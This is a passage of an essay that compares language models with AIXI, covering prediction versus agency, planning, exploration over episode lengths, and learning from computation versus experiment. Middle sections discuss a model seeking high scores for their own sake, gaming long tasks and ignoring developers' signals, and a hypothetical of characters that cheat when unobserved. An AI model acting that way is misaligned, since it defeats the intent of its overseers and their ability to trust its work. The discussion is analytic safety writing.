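In a very simple test environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1, and its reward equals its choice. For some sequences of actions that no program can produce, the joint predictor does not reliably learn this rule, and the probability it assigns to the whole series of rewards falls toward zero. AIXI's mixture learns the rule whatever actions the agent takes.

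This result is weaker evidence against language models than it first seems. The joint predictor's probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than one, as M's can. If the predictor scales them up to sum to one, it eventually learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions are taken. A neural network's output probabilities already sum to one. Wyeth and Hutter leave open what happens in random environments, and whether joint AIXI would ever choose the damaging actions itself.

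A predictor of transcripts also treats its own past actions as evidence, so its behavior can distinguish it from an agent. Suppose a model is playing chess and the transcript shows that it has made ten bad moves. An agent trying to win looks for the best move from the current position, but a predictor may infer that it is predicting a weak player and make another bad move. Reinforcement learning should reduce this effect, so this test can also measure how far training has moved a model away from prediction.

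Another test gives the model reliable information about what most helpful assistants do. That should change a predictor's behavior more than an agent's, although an agent might also take the information as good advice. Sampling many answers to the same prompt avoids this problem. If 1% of the characters that fit the prompt would cheat when they thought nobody was watching, a predictor should cheat in roughly 1% of its answers. An agent with a fixed goal should cheat in nearly all of them or almost none.

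### From forecasting moves to choosing them

Pretraining gives a model nothing that corresponds to the maxima in AIXI's formula. The probability a pretrained model assigns to a chess move reflects how often players in the records would make that move, not how often the move wins. Such a model can write plans because people do, but its plans will be about as good as those of the writers the prompt suggests.

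Developers can supply the maximization from outside the model. A commenter on the announcement of AIXI Labs proposed that a language model could generate the available actions and write programs that define the reward, while a separate planner chooses among the actions. The reply was that the group has much the same idea and calls it MC-AIXI-LLM, after MC-AIXI, an earlier approximation of AIXI that plans by sampling possible futures. Suwandi's bound applies to any such system that uses the language model to predict what follows an action.

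Reinforcement learning can train a model to plan, since reasoning that compares options often leads to higher scores. Astra was planning in the ordinary sense when it wrote programs to find routes through a maze, but it had learned to plan because planning was useful. Unlike AIXI, which compares every possible plan in every environment, a trained model may fail to plan in situations where its training never rewarded planning.

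In *Bridging Predictive Minds*, Kulveit describes a different gap, arguing that language models fit the theory of active inference except that they lack a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the results. Tools have since closed much of this loop within a single task, as when a coding agent runs its program and reads the error message. Kulveit suggests that a closed loop could make models more self-aware and give them a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the world.

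A drive to reduce prediction error would not make a model behave like AIXI. On the two-button panel, an agent whose only goal was to reduce this error would press A forever, because it can predict what A gives but is unsure about B. AIXI presses B whenever the possible gain justifies the risk. A feedback loop lets an agent see the results of its experiments, but the agent's objective determines which ones it runs.

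### Information that pays off too late

Pretraining can teach a model to copy the experiments in its data, but gives it no reason of its own to seek information. Reinforcement learning can supply that reason, though only for information that pays off within an episode. If an episode on the panel lasts T presses, without discounting, trying B once is better than always pressing A when

```
p > 1 / (T + 1)
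```

Trying the button raises average earnings only if p, its chance of being good, is above 1/11 with ten presses, or above 1/1,001 with 1,000 presses. A model trained in ten-press episodes has therefore never earned more on average by trying a button with a 5% chance of being good, but AIXI would try it at once in a life of 1,000 presses.

The model might still have learned the general principle, in which case it would take the longer life into account. Training on episodes of many different lengths would encourage this, because the model would have to adjust its behavior to the time left. If every training episode has the same length, a fixed level of caution earns as much reward as working out the right level from the episode's length.

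An episode boundary also removes any reason to learn something for use in a later episode. AIXI has no such boundary, so it would accept a poor result today if what it learned would more than make up for it next year.

### One reward, or a signal from people

AIXI Labs expects these differences to shrink. Its founders believe that agents trained by continual reinforcement learning over long horizons "converge towards some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful. In continual learning, the agent keeps learning throughout its life. The founders say the claim needs to be more rigorous, and they are unsure how closely such agents will converge. Their open questions include how an agent should reason about itself as it improves, and how limits on computation and model size affect the preference for simple explanations.

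In the discussion, someone writing for the organization goes further and calls language models "the best known AIXI approximation". That may be fair in comparison with earlier approximations, which managed only small games and mazes. But it doesn't mean language models are close to AIXI, because the best evidence concerns prediction, and AIXI also uses its predictions to choose actions.

The commenter who doubts the whole approach finds it plausible that theorists can define a series of agents that converges to something like AIXI, but sees little reason to think that the systems companies actually train will do so. AIXI treats the reward as the goal itself, so an agent that was perfect at AIXI's task would ignore what developers meant to signal with the reward.

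The commenter thinks practical training is better modeled as an assistance game, in which an agent has to work out what a person wants from their signals. The commenter concedes that developers may not always train in short episodes, but argues that whatever replaces this method must still let them signal what they want.

The commenter describes current training well. A language model's reward comes from many different graders, each for its own task, so there is no single quantity to pursue across tasks. A model could learn to do what each task requires, or to seek high scores for their own sake. Both earn the same reward as long as the graders make no mistakes, so training alone cannot determine which one the model learns.

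Longer tasks would be a harder test of this, because a month of work is harder to judge than one paragraph and offers more ways to raise the score without doing what the developers wanted. That is a reason to take AIXI seriously as a warning, even if no company sets out to build it. The commenter would like to see a series of agents that get steadily better at assistance games until one starts to ignore people's signals, as AIXI would. AIXI Labs does not recommend reinforcement learning that makes language models more like AIXI, and a reply in the discussion adds that AIXI Labs would, if anything, argue against such training.

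According to the announcement, Cole Wyeth, a founder of AIXI Labs and the coauthor of the work on joint AIXI, has become increasingly convinced that superintelligence could arrive quite soon, partly because predictions based on an earlier account of what language models could not do turned out poorly. This is a reason to distrust confident claims that some missing component will hold language models back for long. But it is not much evidence that they are converging to AIXI, because a model can become more capable without pursuing a single reward.

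### What computation can supply

One argument for a firm line between language models and AIXI is that a model trained only on human Go games from before 2014 could not learn to beat AlphaGo, so some abilities must lie beyond prediction. This is probably right about prediction, but the old games do not lack any observation needed to beat AlphaGo. The rules of Go determine the best moves in every position, so a system that knew the rules and had unlimited computing power would not need to see any games.

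A perfect predictor of human Go games would still play like a human, because it would also predict human mistakes. AIXI could infer the rules from the same games and then plan better moves than anyone in the records had played. Its advantage here comes from planning. AlphaZero's self-play required an enormous amount of computation, but it revealed no fact that the rules did not already imply.

Predicting text can also take more skill than writing it. Someone who multiplies 83 by 97 can then write "8,051 = 83 × 97". A model that has read only "8,051 =" must factor the number to predict the rest, and factoring is much harder than multiplying when the numbers are long. A predictor might therefore learn abilities that the people who wrote its training text lacked.

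Even so, a perfect predictor would not always give true answers. In October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof needed no new measurement, since it follows from the axioms of mathematics. But suppose a perfect predictor of text written before that date had been given the words "Here is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture". Even if it could have worked out a correct proof, it should have continued with a failed attempt, since that is what would usually have followed those words.

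A computer can check each step of a formal proof, so reinforcement learning can make the correct continuation more probable. The model can improve through its own attempts, without any new observations of the world. Bloem points out that processing data cannot increase the information in it, though it can add structure that a model can learn from. Similarly, a proof shows a mathematician that the axioms they already had imply the theorem.

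However, no amount of computation can reveal what button B gives. The model has to press it or read what happened when someone else did.

Most practical questions involve both kinds of ignorance. A chemist looking for a drug among 1,000 compounds may be able to calculate that 990 of them cannot work, but still has to test the other ten. A model that is very good at mathematics could therefore learn far more from each experiment than a person would and still need experiments.

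The difference also affects how fast training can improve a model. A proof checker can check thousands of attempts in a day without harming anyone, whereas a new medical treatment may need a trial that takes years, and a bad treatment can kill a patient.
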